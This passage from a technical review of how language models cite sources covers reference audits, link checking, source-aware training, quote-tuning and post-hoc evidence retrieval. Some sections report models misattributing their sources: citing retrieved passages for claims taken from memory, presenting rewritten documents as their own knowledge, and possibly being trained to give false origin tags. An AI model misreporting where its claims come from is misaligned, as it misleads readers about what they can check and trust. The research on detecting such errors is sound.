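| Rao and Callison-Burch | On | Not the aim, since the prompts name real papers | Yes |
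| Rao and colleagues | On | Web addresses only | No |

None of the studies in the table tests whether a real work supports a particular claim or whether it influenced the model. Often there is no claim to test, because the prompt is only a request for papers on a topic. The share of references that pass such an audit is therefore an upper limit on the share that would help a reader check an answer.

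### Looking references up

Looking a reference up in a database is the most direct test for fabrication, but a failed lookup is weaker evidence when fabrications are rare. Xu and colleagues checked 400 of the model-written references that their software had rejected and found that 392 were invalid. They then ran the software on 2.2 million references in published conference papers, where fabrications are rare, and it flagged 2,530. Sixteen assistants checked these by hand over about a month and found that only 739 (29%) were invalid. Most of the others were real papers that the automatic search had missed.

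Conferences that screen submissions face the same problem. According to *HALLMARK* (2026), a benchmark for automated reference checkers, the machine learning conference ICLR 2026 ran such a checker and reported a significant rate of false alarms.

A lookup can also let a bad reference through. Xu and colleagues found one untraceable article that had an entry in Google Scholar only because other papers cited it. Such entries may become more common. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Yin, 2026) audits papers in four large repositories and conservatively estimates that those from 2025 contain 146,932 references to nonexistent works.

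It helps to look up the identifier as well as the title. In Topaz and colleagues' audit, one model paired the exact title of a real cardiovascular study with the PubMed number of an orthodontics paper.

### Asking about the authors again and again

Agrawal, Suzgun and colleagues (2023), in *Do Language Models Know When They're Hallucinating References?*, proposed a test that needs no database. The tester takes a title that the model has produced, starts several fresh conversations, and asks in each one who wrote the work. Models tend to name the same authors each time for a real work and different ones for an invented work, so agreement between the lists indicates that the work exists. (Some detectors for ordinary answers use the same idea, sampling an answer several times and comparing the versions.)

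The errors that Topaz and colleagues found can cause this test to flag real papers as fabricated. If a model has memorized only a paper's first author and generates incorrect names for the others, its lists of authors will differ. Comparing only the first authors might reduce these false alarms.

Asking the model outright whether a reference is real works badly. Xu and colleagues gave each of 13 models 100 references, half of them invalid, and the models judged only 38% correctly on average, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

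Repeating the original request is more promising. In Naser's audit, 88.9% of the references that a model gave in at least two of three runs matched a database record, against 28.6% of those it gave only once. Agreement between models was also a good sign, with matches for 95.6% of the titles that three or more models produced and 16.5% of those that only one produced. If these figures include the prompts with supplied lists, they overstate how well agreement identifies real references, because models choosing from the same list of real papers will often agree.

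Repetition also favours famous works, which models recall reliably. A real but obscure paper may appear only once and fail the test. Some fabrications also recur. Xu and colleagues measured the share of references that repeated an earlier title, which for DeepSeek's model was 0.58 among valid references and 0.23 among invalid ones.

### Testing web addresses against an archive

A dead link is weaker evidence of fabrication than a missing title, because real pages often disappear. Rao and colleagues distinguish stale links from fabricated ones with the Wayback Machine, a public archive of past versions of web pages. If their software can't open an address, it searches the archive for a saved copy from any date. They count the address as stale if a copy shows that the page once existed, and as fabricated if there is no copy.

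The test wrongly counts a real page as fabricated if the archive never saved it, and a made-up address as live if the website redirects it to another page.

In April 2026, Rao and colleagues reported that ten systems from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic each fabricated between 3.0% and 13.3% of their links on a set of 100 research questions. All ten had web search or a "deep research" mode that searches repeatedly, so these are not closed-book rates. Models without web access do much worse. In an earlier medical study by Wu and colleagues, cited by Rao and colleagues, only 40–70% of the addresses such models gave were valid.

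The archive had no copy of any dead link from four of the OpenAI models: GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini, and the search versions of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. It had copies of about 60% of the dead links from two Claude models. Search engines sometimes return pages that have since vanished, so a model that copies addresses from search results should produce some dead links to pages that once existed. The lack of archived copies suggests that the four OpenAI models wrote the dead addresses from memory.

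This evidence is limited, because each of the four models had only about 18 to 35 dead links and Rao and colleagues could not inspect OpenAI's search system. Still, the evidence makes it more likely that some of the GPT-4o links Strauss and colleagues could not find in the search logs also came from the model's memory.

Rao and colleagues released the test as a free tool called urlhealth, and let three models use it to check and replace their own links while answering 435 questions. They report these shares of dead links:

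| Model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 16.0% | 0.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 6.1% | 0.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4.9% | 0.8% |

The true remainder is less certain than the table suggests. A separate breakdown lists 1.8% of GPT-5.1's addresses as likely fabricated, and the tool could not classify 10% to 20% of each model's addresses, often because websites block automated visitors. In a later check with a real browser, 89% of a sample of unclassified addresses worked or were merely blocked.

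The smaller GPT-5-nano benefited less. It kept generating addresses the tool had already rejected, and 7.5% of the links in its final answers were still not live.

GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 could search for a replacement when a link failed. Gemini 2.5 Pro searched first and checked its links in a separate turn, because Google's API does not allow its search and an outside tool to run together. A closed-book model with the same link-checking tool could delete a bad address, but without search results it would have to guess a new one from memory. A live link only shows that a page exists, so someone still has to read it.

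### Asking for a quotation or a recitation first

Some prompts ask the model to draw on remembered text before or while it answers, without asking for a reference. In *"According to..."*, Weller, Marone and colleagues (2023) gave the model questions with added instructions, such as to answer according to Wikipedia. They wanted the model to repeat wording from its training data, on the theory that such wording is more likely to be accurate than newly composed text.

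The score used to measure the effect is the share of an answer's overlapping 25-character runs that also occur in the chosen corpus. An answer of 100 characters contains 76 of these runs, so if 38 of them occur in Wikipedia, the score is 0.5. A compact index of the corpus makes the check fast.

In tests on Wikipedia, medical papers from PubMed and the US tax code, prompts that named a corpus increased the overlap between the model's answers and that corpus, and often made the answers more accurate. Prompts that told the model to avoid the corpus reduced the overlap.

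A high score does not identify a source, though. The phrase "was born in Warsaw, Poland" is long enough to count as a match, but it appears on many pages. It would also match in a false sentence about someone born elsewhere.

Sun, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Recitation-Augmented Language Models*, had the model write out a relevant passage from memory and then answer with that passage in its context. The prompt included a few worked examples of this. In one version, the model recited several different passages, answered from each, and gave the most common answer. Recitation improved the accuracy of several models on standard sets of factual questions, including TriviaQA.

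The model wrote the recited passage, so it can contain the same errors as the answer, even though it looks like the evidence a retrieval system would supply. It becomes useful for attribution only if someone finds a real document with the same content. A recited paragraph gives them more distinctive wording to search for than a one-word answer like "Warsaw".

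## Training a model to cite documents from memory

Ordinary training text rarely identifies the document it comes from. A developer who controls training can attach a name to every document and train the model to give that name whenever it states a fact from the document. The citation is still internal, because the model looks nothing up when it answers, but the developer knows that every document with such a name was in the training data.

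### Identifiers in the training text

Khalifa, Wadden and colleagues (2024), in *Source-Aware Training Enables Knowledge Attribution in Language Models*, tested an early version of this idea on TinyLlama, a 1.1-billion-parameter model. They invented people, so that the facts could not be in the model's earlier training data, and built 100,000 short documents that each mix facts about two to four of them, such as where they were born, studied and work. Each fact appears in only one document. One document includes the fact that Lora Johnston works at Microsoft Teams, along with facts about three other people. Its identifier, bro-goo-aus-joh, joins the first three letters of the four surnames in random order.

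Source-aware training has two stages. The model first trains on the documents with their identifiers inserted, predicting each next token as usual. Then comes instruction tuning, which means training on example requests paired with good replies. Here each reply is an answer followed by an identifier. If z is the question, r the answer and c the identifier, this stage maximises

log P(r | z) + log P(c | r, z).

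The examples came from half of the documents. Khalifa and colleagues tested the model on the other half to see whether it could cite documents that had never appeared in an example.

The result depended on the identifier's position. When it appeared once, at the start or end of a document, the model rarely cited the test documents correctly, even though it could answer questions about them. Khalifa and colleagues suggest that the model had linked the identifier to the document as a whole, whereas a question involves only one fact from it. Repeating the identifier after every sentence solved this but added about 80% to the training text. The model then answered 88.8% of the questions correctly, and its first choice of identifier was right for 47.3% of those correct answers. Another fix, which added less training text, was to put the identifier once at the end and train the model to recite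 the rest of the document before giving the identifier, though this makes every answer longer. The model also had to see each document several times with its sentences in different orders.

A model might guess part of an identifier from a surname in the question. If TinyLlama had relied on such guesses, two questions about people with the same surname would have produced similar lists of likely identifiers. But across 352,000 such pairs, the average overlap between the top-ten lists was only 0.08 on a scale from 0 to 1. The model still chose the correct identifier 39.8% of the time when the identifiers were random eight-digit numbers.

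So a small model can learn to link individual facts to documents, but these documents were much tidier than real text. Every sentence followed a template, and each fact had only one source.

### One article's route through Cite Pretrain

In *Cite Pretrain*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2025) applied the same two-stage approach to real documents. Their corpus of about 392 million tokens combines Wikipedia articles, web pages from the public archive Common Crawl, 22,743 scientific papers and 7,182 documents from RepliQA, a collection of invented texts. They started from open models, mainly two sizes of Alibaba's Qwen-2.5. These models had probably already been trained on much of the Wikipedia text, but the RepliQA documents were written after that training.

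Each document's identifier is its title. In a preliminary test on the scientific papers, a Llama model with about a billion parameters read a paper and ranked the possible identifiers. It ranked the correct identifier first 53.3% of the time when the identifiers were titles, and 2.0% of the time when they were numbers that encoded a paper's topic. A model can connect the words of a paper to the words of a title much more easily than to digits. Where documents had no usable title or shared one, another model wrote a new title.

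One of the Wikipedia articles is "Jack Arnold (director)", about the man who directed *Creature from the Black Lagoon*. The article goes through training like this.

*Passive indexing* adds an article's title to the end of each chunk of the article, and the model trains on the result as ordinary text. Khalifa and colleagues did something similar with an identifier at the end of a document, and Huang and colleagues use passive indexing as their baseline.

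*Forward augmentation* trains the model to recall a source's facts from its title. One model picks out important names and concepts in the article, and another writes questions about them that mention the title. In one published example, the question is how the television series *Alias Smith and Jones* is connected to Arnold's career as described in "Jack Arnold (director)", and the answer is that he directed several episodes. The article is not in the input during this training, so the model has to answer from memory.

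The same synthetic answer places the series in the 1950s, although the series ran from 1971 to 1973. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that generated text can introduce errors. Such errors are especially problematic for attribution because they train the model to cite a real article for a false claim.

*Backward augmentation* goes from facts to sources. Software takes a passage from the article, searches the corpus for related passages in other documents, and forms a group of two to four passages. A model then writes a question that requires several of these passages, along with an answer that names a title after each claim. For example, the Arnold passage might be grouped with one from an article about *Creature from the Black Lagoon*. The question could ask how the studio filmed the underwater scenes and what the director did later in television. The answer would cite the film's article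 for the first part and Arnold's for the second. A filter discards about 5% of the generated examples because their titles are unusable.

Huang and colleagues call the combination of forward and backward augmentation *active indexing*. Instruction tuning then teaches the model to answer questions with citations.

Suppose a user asks which director of 1950s monster films later worked on *Alias Smith and Jones*. The model writes its answer and then a marker that opens a citation. The software then allows only tokens that continue a title in the corpus. After "Jack Arnold", the model can write "(director)", but it can't write the title of a biography that doesn't exist.

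This restriction prevents fabricated references, which were common in the audits of unmodified models, but the model can still choose the wrong title. Because every wrong citation leads to a real document, looking up the title won't expose the error.

### Better citations, most of them still wrong

The table gives citation precision, in percent, for the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen-2.5 and for OpenAI's GPT-4.1, which Huang and colleagues prompted with three examples but did not train.

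| Training before instruction tuning | Wikipedia questions | Web-page questions | Scientific papers | New documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.0 | 5.9 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Passive indexing | 24.1 | 8.9 | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| Forward augmentation only | 26.7 | 18.6 | 23.6 | 12.6 |
| Backward augmentation only | 31.4 | 28.0 | 30.8 | 21.6 |
| Active indexing (both) | 30.9 | 29.3 | 32.6 | 24.4 |
| GPT-4.1, prompted only | 23.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | Not tested |

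For the Wikipedia and web-page questions, an entailment checker judged whether the cited document supported the claim. For the papers and new documents, the citation had to match the document the question was based on. This rule counted some valid citations as wrong. In a version of the model trained only on the new documents, 7% of test answers cited a different document that supported them.

Passive indexing, which repeats the title after each fact, had worked on the invented biographies but barely helped on the papers and the new documents, reaching only 2.5% on both. Real questions usually paraphrase a document or combine facts from it, and a model that has only seen a title next to the original wording doesn't learn to recognise the facts in other forms. Active indexing did far better, but about two-thirds of its citations were wrong on the papers and about three-quarters on the new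 documents.

GPT-4.1 was at a disadvantage in the tests where it scored zero. Software had written many of the web pages' titles for this study, so GPT-4.1 could not have known them. The papers had real titles, but GPT-4.1 had to name the exact paper, and the researchers could not restrict its output to titles in the corpus. The restriction alone does not explain the gap between GPT-4.1 and the indexed Qwen model, since Qwen with the restriction but without indexing scored 0.6%. Yet GPT-4.1's answers about the papers were more accurate, scoring 93.0 against 66.6 for the indexed Qwen model. A model can evidently know a subject well without being able to link each fact to a title.

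Larger models cited better after active indexing. On the new documents, precision rose from 10.5% for the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model to 30.8% for the 14-billion-parameter one. Llama-3.1, with 8 billion parameters, reached 36.2%. Huang and colleagues tested no model with more than 14 billion parameters, so it is unclear how far the trend continues.

### Titles that a model can guess

Indexing made the least difference on the Wikipedia questions, because Qwen could already cite many of the right articles. Wikipedia usually names an article after the person, place or thing it describes. A model citing a source for Marie Curie's birthplace can write "Marie Curie" and probably be right, without any record of learning the fact there. Models have also seen many Wikipedia titles in ordinary training.

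In a small test on TriviaQA, the quiz questions that Kandpal and colleagues used, a Llama model with about a billion parameters and no indexing guessed the right article to cite 59.6% of the time but answered only 34.7% of the questions correctly. Passive indexing raised its citation precision by less than two points.

To find out whether active indexing teaches anything beyond guessing, Huang and colleagues used the model trained only on the RepliQA documents. For each question and answer, separate software ranked all 6,822 titles by how similar they were in meaning to the text. If the correct title came near the top, a model could have guessed it. They then divided the questions into four groups:

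| How easy the title is to guess | Average rank of the correct title | Citation precision |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 2 | 55.9% |
| Medium | 10 | 49.6% |
| Hard | 60 | 40.1% |
| Very hard | 761 | 40.0% |

Precision is higher when titles are easy to guess, but it levels off at about 40% when they are hard to guess. Choosing at random among thousands of titles would give far lower precision, so the model must have learned something about which document contains which fact.

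The test does not rule out guessing completely, because a language model may detect connections between a fact and a title that the ranking software misses. Meaningless identifiers would be a cleaner test. Khalifa and colleagues used random numbers as identifiers, but only for template sentences about invented people. Another option is a benchmark such as FakeWiki, which Li and colleagues built from 3,537 fabricated articles. It includes "anti-documents", which resemble the source of an answer but do not support it.

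### Remembering a title and using it

A model can memorize a document's title and still fail to cite the document when answering a question. Huang and colleagues measured this by giving the RepliQA models different amounts of information and checking whether the models ranked the correct title first.

| What the model is given | Passive indexing | Passive indexing, more repetition | Active indexing |
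|---|---|---|---|
| The full document | 27.0% | 74.6% | 95.2% |
| Part of the document | 5.8% | 10.6% | 72.8% |
| The question and the correct answer | 8.6% | 6.6% | 66.4% |
| The question and the model's own answer | 7.8% | 6.0% | 54.2% |

With active indexing, the model has memorized nearly every title, but its score falls 41 percentage points between the first row and the last. Much of that drop occurs when the model is given only part of a document, which probably contains fewer clues to the title. The score falls another 12 points when the model has to work from its own answer, because a wrong or vague answer points to the wrong document.

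With passive indexing, more repetition made the model much better at naming a document it had just read but slightly worse at citing one in an answer. A developer who tested only the first ability would therefore choose the wrong training method.

The correct title was among the top ten for 88.4% of the model's own answers. This suggests the model could be useful even when its first choice is wrong. It could propose ten documents, and a person or an entailment checker could read them and pick the one that supports the answer.

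Some wrong citations look convincing. Asked how Boston was dealing with unequal access to technology, the model cited "Integrative Technologies in Smart City Infrastructure". The title fits the subject, but the document does not support the answer, and the right document was about Boston's infrastructure plans. Another answer, on why online communities decline as they grow, received full marks for correctness even though it repeatedly cited a document about the far right in Canada.

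### Cost and scale

Active indexing added 2.75 billion tokens of synthetic text, about seven times the size of the original corpus. Training the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on all the text took 80 hours on four Nvidia H200 chips, or 320 chip-hours, compared with 43 for passive indexing. Once trained, the model answers without searching for or reading passages, while the retrieval system in the comparison needed about 130 times as many input tokens per question.

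In an experiment on RepliQA alone, Huang and colleagues increased the synthetic text to 16 times the size of the original documents, and citation precision was still rising at that point. Repeating the original documents and titles gave no such benefit. Paraphrasing helped less than active indexing, apparently because paraphrases never make the model use a title to answer a question.

Applying the same method to a whole pretraining corpus would be much harder. At seven synthetic tokens per original token, a corpus of 10 trillion tokens would need 70 trillion tokens of synthetic text. It would also contain vastly more documents, so the model would have more similar titles to confuse. The quality of the synthetic text matters too. When a small Qwen model replaced GPT-4.1-mini as the writer of the backward examples, Llama-3-8B's precision on RepliQA fell from 30.6% to 25.3%, even though the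 Qwen model produced more text.

Schreieder and colleagues attribute the slow progress in this area partly to such limits on scale and partly to the difficulty of training models to cite reliably. Khalifa and colleagues suggest indexing only sources known to be reliable, such as Wikipedia. That would leave less to index, but the model could then cite only those sources, even if it had learned from others.

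Extra training can also damage what a model already knows. Training on RepliQA alone raised the model's perplexity on Wikipedia text, a measure of how badly it predicts that text, from 6.7 to 26.5. The identifiers do not seem to be the cause, because training on the same documents without titles raised perplexity even more, to 32.2. The more likely cause is training on such a narrow collection, and a broader mix of text might avoid much of the damage.

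A developer also has to keep training the model to keep its citations current, because the model can't cite a new page from memory until it has trained on it.

### Combining memory with retrieval

Internal citations can be used alongside retrieval. Huang and colleagues compared the two on the RepliQA questions, using both good and poor retrieval. The good retrieval system compared texts by meaning, while the poor one drew 80% of its documents from BM25, a standard keyword-search formula that ranks documents by the words they share with the question and gives rare words more weight.

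They also built two hybrids. The joint system reads the retrieved documents, judges whether they are sufficient, and answers from both the documents and its memory. The fallback system first tries to answer from the documents alone, and passes the question to the joint system if the documents seem insufficient. The table shows the share of correct answers.

| System | Good retrieval | Poor retrieval |
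|---|---|---|
| Memory only | 31.9% | 31.9% |
| Retrieval only | 62.2% | 19.8% |
| Joint | 59.2% | 36.1% |
| Fallback | 62.5% | 32.9% |
| Better of memory and retrieval for each question | 70.5% | 41.8% |

The last row is a theoretical ceiling for choosing between the two, because it requires knowing which answer is right.

Memory is useful mainly when retrieval is poor. With good retrieval, the fallback system beat retrieval alone by only 0.3 percentage points. For 8.3% of the questions, memory was right and retrieval was wrong, and the fallback system got only 6% of those right because it almost always relied on the documents. This is sensible when the documents are usually right, but it means that the system rarely benefits from the model's memory.

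A hybrid also has to show the reader which citations come from memory and which from retrieved text. Ordinary citation markers don't do this. *Cited but Unused* (2026) gave models passages altered to contradict the values that the models would assert from memory. In four open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, 89% to 100% of the claims that used the remembered value still carried a citation to a passage. The samples were small, with 35 to 70 such claims per model, but the models clearly did not reserve citations for claims taken from the text.

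Shen, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Transparentize the Internal and External Knowledge Utilization in LLMs with Trustworthy Citation*, propose labelling retrieved knowledge and the model's own knowledge separately. Their training method, INTRALIGN, teaches a model to cite retrieved text word for word and to fill gaps with an "internal reference", a short passage it writes from memory with a confidence score. For example, the model has to name the capital of the country where the Treaty on European Union was signed. It cites a retrieved document for the signing in Maastricht, in the Netherlands, then writes an internal reference stating that the capital of the Netherlands is Amsterdam, with a confidence of 0.8.

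To set the target for that score, the researchers have the model write several passages on the question and count how many contain the correct answer. If eight out of ten do, the target is 0.8. They then test the trained model's scores by sorting its internal references into groups Bₘ with similar stated confidence, and computing the expected calibration error:

ECE = Σₘ (|Bₘ| / N) × |share of Bₘ that is true − average confidence in Bₘ|

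where N is the total number of references. If a model gives ten references a confidence of 0.8 and seven are true, that group has an error of 0.1. For questions where the retrieved documents did not contain the answer but the model knew it, INTRALIGN brought the error down to 0.09 for Llama-3.1 with 70 billion parameters. Prompting the same model to follow the same format gave 0.12.

In the same setting, internal references supported 89.8% of the statements they accompanied. But an internal reference doesn't identify a document and, like a recited passage, can repeat the answer's errors, so a model could score perfectly on this measure even if its statements were false. Internal references are useful mainly for their confidence scores, which readers can use to see which claims most need checking.

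Even the label "internal" can be wrong. Shen and colleagues found that models sometimes rewrote a retrieved document and presented the result as their own knowledge. They call this plagiarism and measured it on questions that a model could not answer from memory. For the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the rate was 5.4% after INTRALIGN training, compared with 14.3% with prompting alone. For the larger Llama model, it was 10.5%, compared with 11.1%.

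Other recent work uses a search tool to find sources. *ATTRICITE* (2026) trains a model with 4 billion parameters to search the scientific literature for the paper cited in a given passage. Training raised its success rate by 10.4 percentage points. The model can find papers it has never memorized, but its results are not evidence of what a closed-book model learned from.

### Whether a learned citation identifies a cause

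Huang and colleagues claim that active indexing connects supporting evidence with causal sources. They argue that because the model learns each fact together with its document's title, later producing that title is evidence both that the document supports the answer and that the model learned the answer from it.

A model can learn to cite a document that did not cause its answer. Suppose a model has already been trained on thousands of pages that say Marie Curie was born in Warsaw. A developer then indexes one encyclopaedia article, and the model learns to cite it for that fact. If the developer had left the article out of the indexing stage, the model would still have answered "Warsaw" because it had learned the fact from the other pages, but it would probably not have cited the article in the same way.

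The results suggest that this is common. On the Wikipedia questions, Qwen scored 19.1 for correctness with no indexing and 27.6 with active indexing, so it could already produce many of the answers. Even on the new documents, it got 24.2% of the answers right without training on them, and 31.9% after. It must have guessed those first answers or worked them out from general knowledge. A model can therefore give a correct answer with a correct citation even when it did not need the document.

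The model can also cite documents for answers it did not write. When given the correct answer, it named the right document 66.4% of the time, more often than for its own answers. The objective in source-aware training likewise uses P(c | r, z), which depends on the text of the question and the answer. A trained citation is therefore a prediction of which document matches a text, whether or not the model wrote that text.

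*DebugLM* (Mo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trained models to tag each response with the dataset behind it, choosing from five datasets on subjects such as medicine and invented authors. The tags were right about 96% of the time. But a separate classifier with only a billion parameters and no access to the first model's weights identified the dataset about 98% of the time. A correct tag is therefore weak evidence that the model has any special knowledge of its own history.

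Mo and colleagues argue that their models do rely on such knowledge. When they made the questions multiple choice, with single-letter answers, DebugLM still gave mostly correct tags, while the outside methods failed on some datasets. That comparison may be unfair, because the outside methods apparently had to match the short answer, whereas DebugLM could also use the question. The researchers also warn that someone could deliberately train a model to give false tags, so that it names the wrong origin for an answer even though the answer's real causes have not changed.

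A direct test would be to retrain the model without the cited document and its synthetic questions, and check whether the answer becomes less likely. Neither Khalifa and colleagues nor Huang and colleagues report such a test. *Did the Model Use That?* applies the equivalent test to information in the prompt, and uses the results to train a model to report whether the information made a difference. Before this training, Qwen3-8B credited certain kinds of information, such as tool output, in about half of the cases where they had no influence. Doing the same for training documents would require using influence scores in place of most of the retraining.

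A learned citation is good evidence of what caused an answer only when a single document contains the fact and nobody could guess it. A model that knows such a fact must have learned it from that document or from text derived from it. The birthdays of the fictional people in Khalifa and colleagues' study meet this condition, but most facts that people ask chatbots about do not.

### Training a model to quote

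Another approach trains the model to repeat its sources' wording without naming the sources. Zhang, Marone and colleagues (2024) call their version Quote-Tuning in *Verifiable by Design*. It builds on the overlap score that Weller and colleagues used for their "according to" prompts, with Wikipedia as the corpus.

For each question, the model writes several answers, and software scores them all. The software then picks two answers of similar length, one of which overlaps with Wikipedia clearly more than the other. The length rule stops the model from learning simply to write longer or shorter answers. A standard method called direct preference optimization then trains the model to favour the answer with more overlap. With y₊ as that answer, y₋ as the other, π as the model in training and π₀ as the original model, it minimises

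−log σ( β [ log (π(y₊ | x) / π₀(y₊ | x)) − log (π(y₋ | x) / π₀(y₋ | x)) ] ),

where x is the question, σ is a function that turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and β controls how strongly training pushes the two answers apart. No person has to judge the answers.

On real search questions, the method raised the overlap score of the 7-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2 from 34.9% to 54.5%. Adding an "according to Wikipedia" instruction to the prompt had raised it to only 36.2%. On a task of continuing Wikipedia passages, the method raised the base version's score from 25.7% to 59.2%. Scores on four tests of general ability fell by less than two points.

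The model also became somewhat more accurate. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, the share of answers that were both true and informative rose from 46.6% to 51.5%. In one example, the original model said LeBron James held the record for NBA Most Valuable Player awards, with four, but credited Bill Russell with five in the same sentence. After Quote-Tuning, it correctly named Kareem Abdul-Jabbar, with six, and much of the sentence matched Wikipedia word for word.

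The quoted parts of an answer can still need checking, although Zhang and colleagues argue that they don't. The score can be the same for many short matches as for a few long ones. As with the "according to" prompts, a short match can occur in a false sentence and does not identify an article.

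## Searching for evidence after the answer is written

Ordinary users can't train a chatbot to cite, but they can look for evidence that supports its answer. Post-hoc retrieval automates this by taking a finished answer, searching the web or a document collection, and attaching the passages that support each part. The method needs no access to the model's weights or training data, so it works on text from any model, or from a person. Of the 126 approaches using outside sources that Schreieder and colleagues counted, 58% retrieve before the model writes and 18% retrieve afterwards.

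### Three claims, from answer to verdict

Suppose a closed-book model answers a question about Marie Curie like this:

> Marie Curie was born in Warsaw. She won her first Nobel Prize in 1911, and she kept a pot of violets on the windowsill of her laboratory.

The birthplace is right but the date is wrong, since Curie won her first prize in 1903. The violets are invented for this example, though they could easily be true. A typical pipeline checks the answer in six steps. Several of the settings below come from *RARR*, which describes a system built mainly at Google (Gao, Dai and colleagues, 2022).

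*Splitting* breaks the answer into single claims, here the birthplace, the prize and the violets. FActScore, a measure that Min and colleagues introduced in 2023, does this with a language model and reports the share of claims that a trusted source such as Wikipedia supports. If the source supports only the birthplace, the answer scores 1/3. Splitting too finely can hide an error. "Curie won a Nobel Prize" and "Curie won a Nobel Prize in 1911" are both true, but neither includes the word "first", which is what makes the answer wrong.

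*Rewriting* makes each claim understandable on its own. For example, "She won her first Nobel Prize in 1911" becomes "Marie Curie won her first Nobel Prize in 1911". SAFE, a 2024 system from Google DeepMind, has a language model rewrite each claim this way before checking it with Google searches.

*Query writing* turns the claims into searches. RARR prompts Google's PaLM model three times to write questions about the answer, then pools the questions. For the claim about the prize, a good query is "When did Marie Curie win her first Nobel Prize?" Searching for the claim's own words is simpler but tends to find pages that agree with it. Gao, Dai and colleagues give the example of a claim that California produces the most peaches. Searching for the claim's own words found an article that repeated it, while searching for "Which state produces the most peaches?" found a newer article that put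 South Carolina first.

In the *retrieval* step, RARR takes the top five Google results for each query, slides a four-sentence window across each page, and keeps the passage that a ranking model scores as most relevant.

*Testing* compares each claim with its passage. An entailment checker can label the passage as supporting the claim, contradicting it, or doing neither. Many checkers merge the last two labels into "not supported", so they would give the wrong date and the violets the same label. RARR instead uses a separate model to check whether the answer and the passage disagree about the query.

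The system can then *attach* a source, *revise* the claim or *flag* it for the reader:

| Claim | Best passage found | Verdict | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marie Curie was born in Warsaw | A biography that gives Warsaw as her birthplace | Supported | Attach the biography |
| Marie Curie won her first Nobel Prize in 1911 | A page listing her prizes in 1903 and 1911 | Contradicted | Change 1911 to 1903 and attach the page |
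| Marie Curie kept violets on her laboratory windowsill | A description of her laboratory that mentions no flowers | Neither | Keep the claim and mark it "no source found" |

### Correcting an answer without replacing it

A system that may revise an answer can cheat. If it replaces the answer with the text of a retrieved page, the page supports every word, but the reader has lost the original answer. Gao, Dai and colleagues therefore score two things. Support is the share of sentences that human annotators judge fully attributable to the evidence. Preservation is

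intent × max(1 − edits / length, 0),

where intent is 1 if annotators judge that the revision keeps the original purpose and 0 otherwise, edits is the number of single-character changes, and length is the number of characters in the original. Changing 1911 to 1903 alters two of the Curie answer's 137 characters, so its preservation is about 0.99.

The table compares RARR with EFEC, an earlier editor trained on Wikipedia claims, when both are given the same evidence. All figures are percentages, and the last column is the harmonic mean of preservation and support after editing.

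| Text to revise | Editor | Support, before and after | Preservation | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM's factual answers | RARR | 35.4 → 43.4 | 83.1 | 57.0 |
| | EFEC | 35.4 → 48.3 | 10.4 | 17.1 |
| PaLM's step-by-step reasoning | RARR | 24.5 → 31.5 | 84.6 | 45.9 |
| | EFEC | 24.5 → 51.7 | 3.8 | 7.1 |
| Replies in conversations | RARR | 13.2 → 28.3 | 78.1 | 41.5 |
| | EFEC | 13.2 → 48.7 | 23.7 | 31.9 |

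EFEC gains more support mainly by deleting text. It often reduces several sentences to one, which is easier to support. RARR keeps most of the text, but more than half of its sentences still lack full support after editing.

The trade-off between supporting an answer with evidence and preserving its text can be largely avoided. When the researchers edited 30 of the factual answers by hand until the evidence supported everything, they preserved 88% of the text. RARR falls short of that partly because its search misses evidence and partly because it leaves claims in place when it finds none.

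RARR also corrects facts one at a time without revising the conclusions that depend on them. When asked whether Homer Simpson needs two hands to count to five, the model answered that one was enough because he has five fingers on each hand. RARR found a page that gave the number as four and corrected it, but left the conclusion unchanged.

Revision can also introduce new errors. *GauntletScore* (Hobbs and Hinson, 2026) cites a public leaderboard on which, in October 2026, the newest models from four leading companies added unsupported content to between 6.5% and 19.2% of their summaries, even though they had the source document. A revised sentence should therefore go through the checker again.

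### Searching before or after the model answers

Bohnet, Tran and colleagues (2022), in *Attributed Question Answering*, were the first to systematically compare systems that answer closed-book and then search for evidence with systems that retrieve first. For each real Google query, a system had to give a short answer and one Wikipedia paragraph supporting it. For 1,000 questions, five trained raters judged whether the paragraph fully supported the answer, and the majority decided.

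In the best post-hoc system, PaLM (540 billion parameters) answered from memory after seeing 64 example questions and answers. The system then searched using the question and answer together, and took the highest-ranked paragraph that contained the answer as evidence. The best retrieve-then-read system found a paragraph first, then had a model with 3 billion parameters answer from it.

| System | Answer matches the reference | Raters found support |
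|---|---|---|
| Retrieve, then read | 41.1% | 65.5% |
| Answer from memory, then search by meaning | 49.5% | 55.6% |
| Answer from memory, then search by keyword (BM25) | 39.5% | 48.6% |
| Name a Wikipedia page from memory | 50.1% | 46.0% |

The best retrieve-then-read system scored about ten points higher on support, well outside the margin of error, but its answers matched the reference less often. The match rate is an unreliable measure of correctness because many questions have several valid answers and some reference answers were out of date, so a system can have more supported answers than matching ones.

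Much of the gap seems to come from the search component. With BM25, the best system of each type scored about the same, 48.5% for retrieving first and 49.1% for answering first. Replacing BM25 with a search model trained on the same kind of questions raised the retrieve-first score to 65.5% but the answer-first score only to 55.6%. A search tool trained to find answers to questions is apparently worse at finding support for an answer already written. A wrong answer makes the task even harder, since there may be no real evidence for it.

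Gao, Yen and colleagues saw a larger gap in citation recall in the 2023 ChatGPT comparison described earlier. Both studies used older models.

More recent comparisons favour citing afterwards in some respects. Saxena, Padia and colleagues (2025), in *Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation*, tested citing during generation against citing afterwards on four datasets, mostly with Llama-3.1-8B. They conclude that post-hoc methods should be the default where stakes are high. Their two retrieval-based versions provide the fairest test of timing because they shared the same search components. Coverage is the share of the correct citations that appear in the response, and correctness combines citation precision and recall.

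| Dataset | Coverage: during → after | Correctness: during → after |
|---|---|---|
| Open questions, short documents | 34.0% → 62.0% | 31.9% → 34.0% |
| Open questions, long documents | 57.7% → 78.0% | 16.7% → 9.3% |
| Scientific citations | 80.2% → 81.4% | 28.2% → 27.2% |
| Fact verification | 70.2% → 75.4% | 76.9% → 67.1% |

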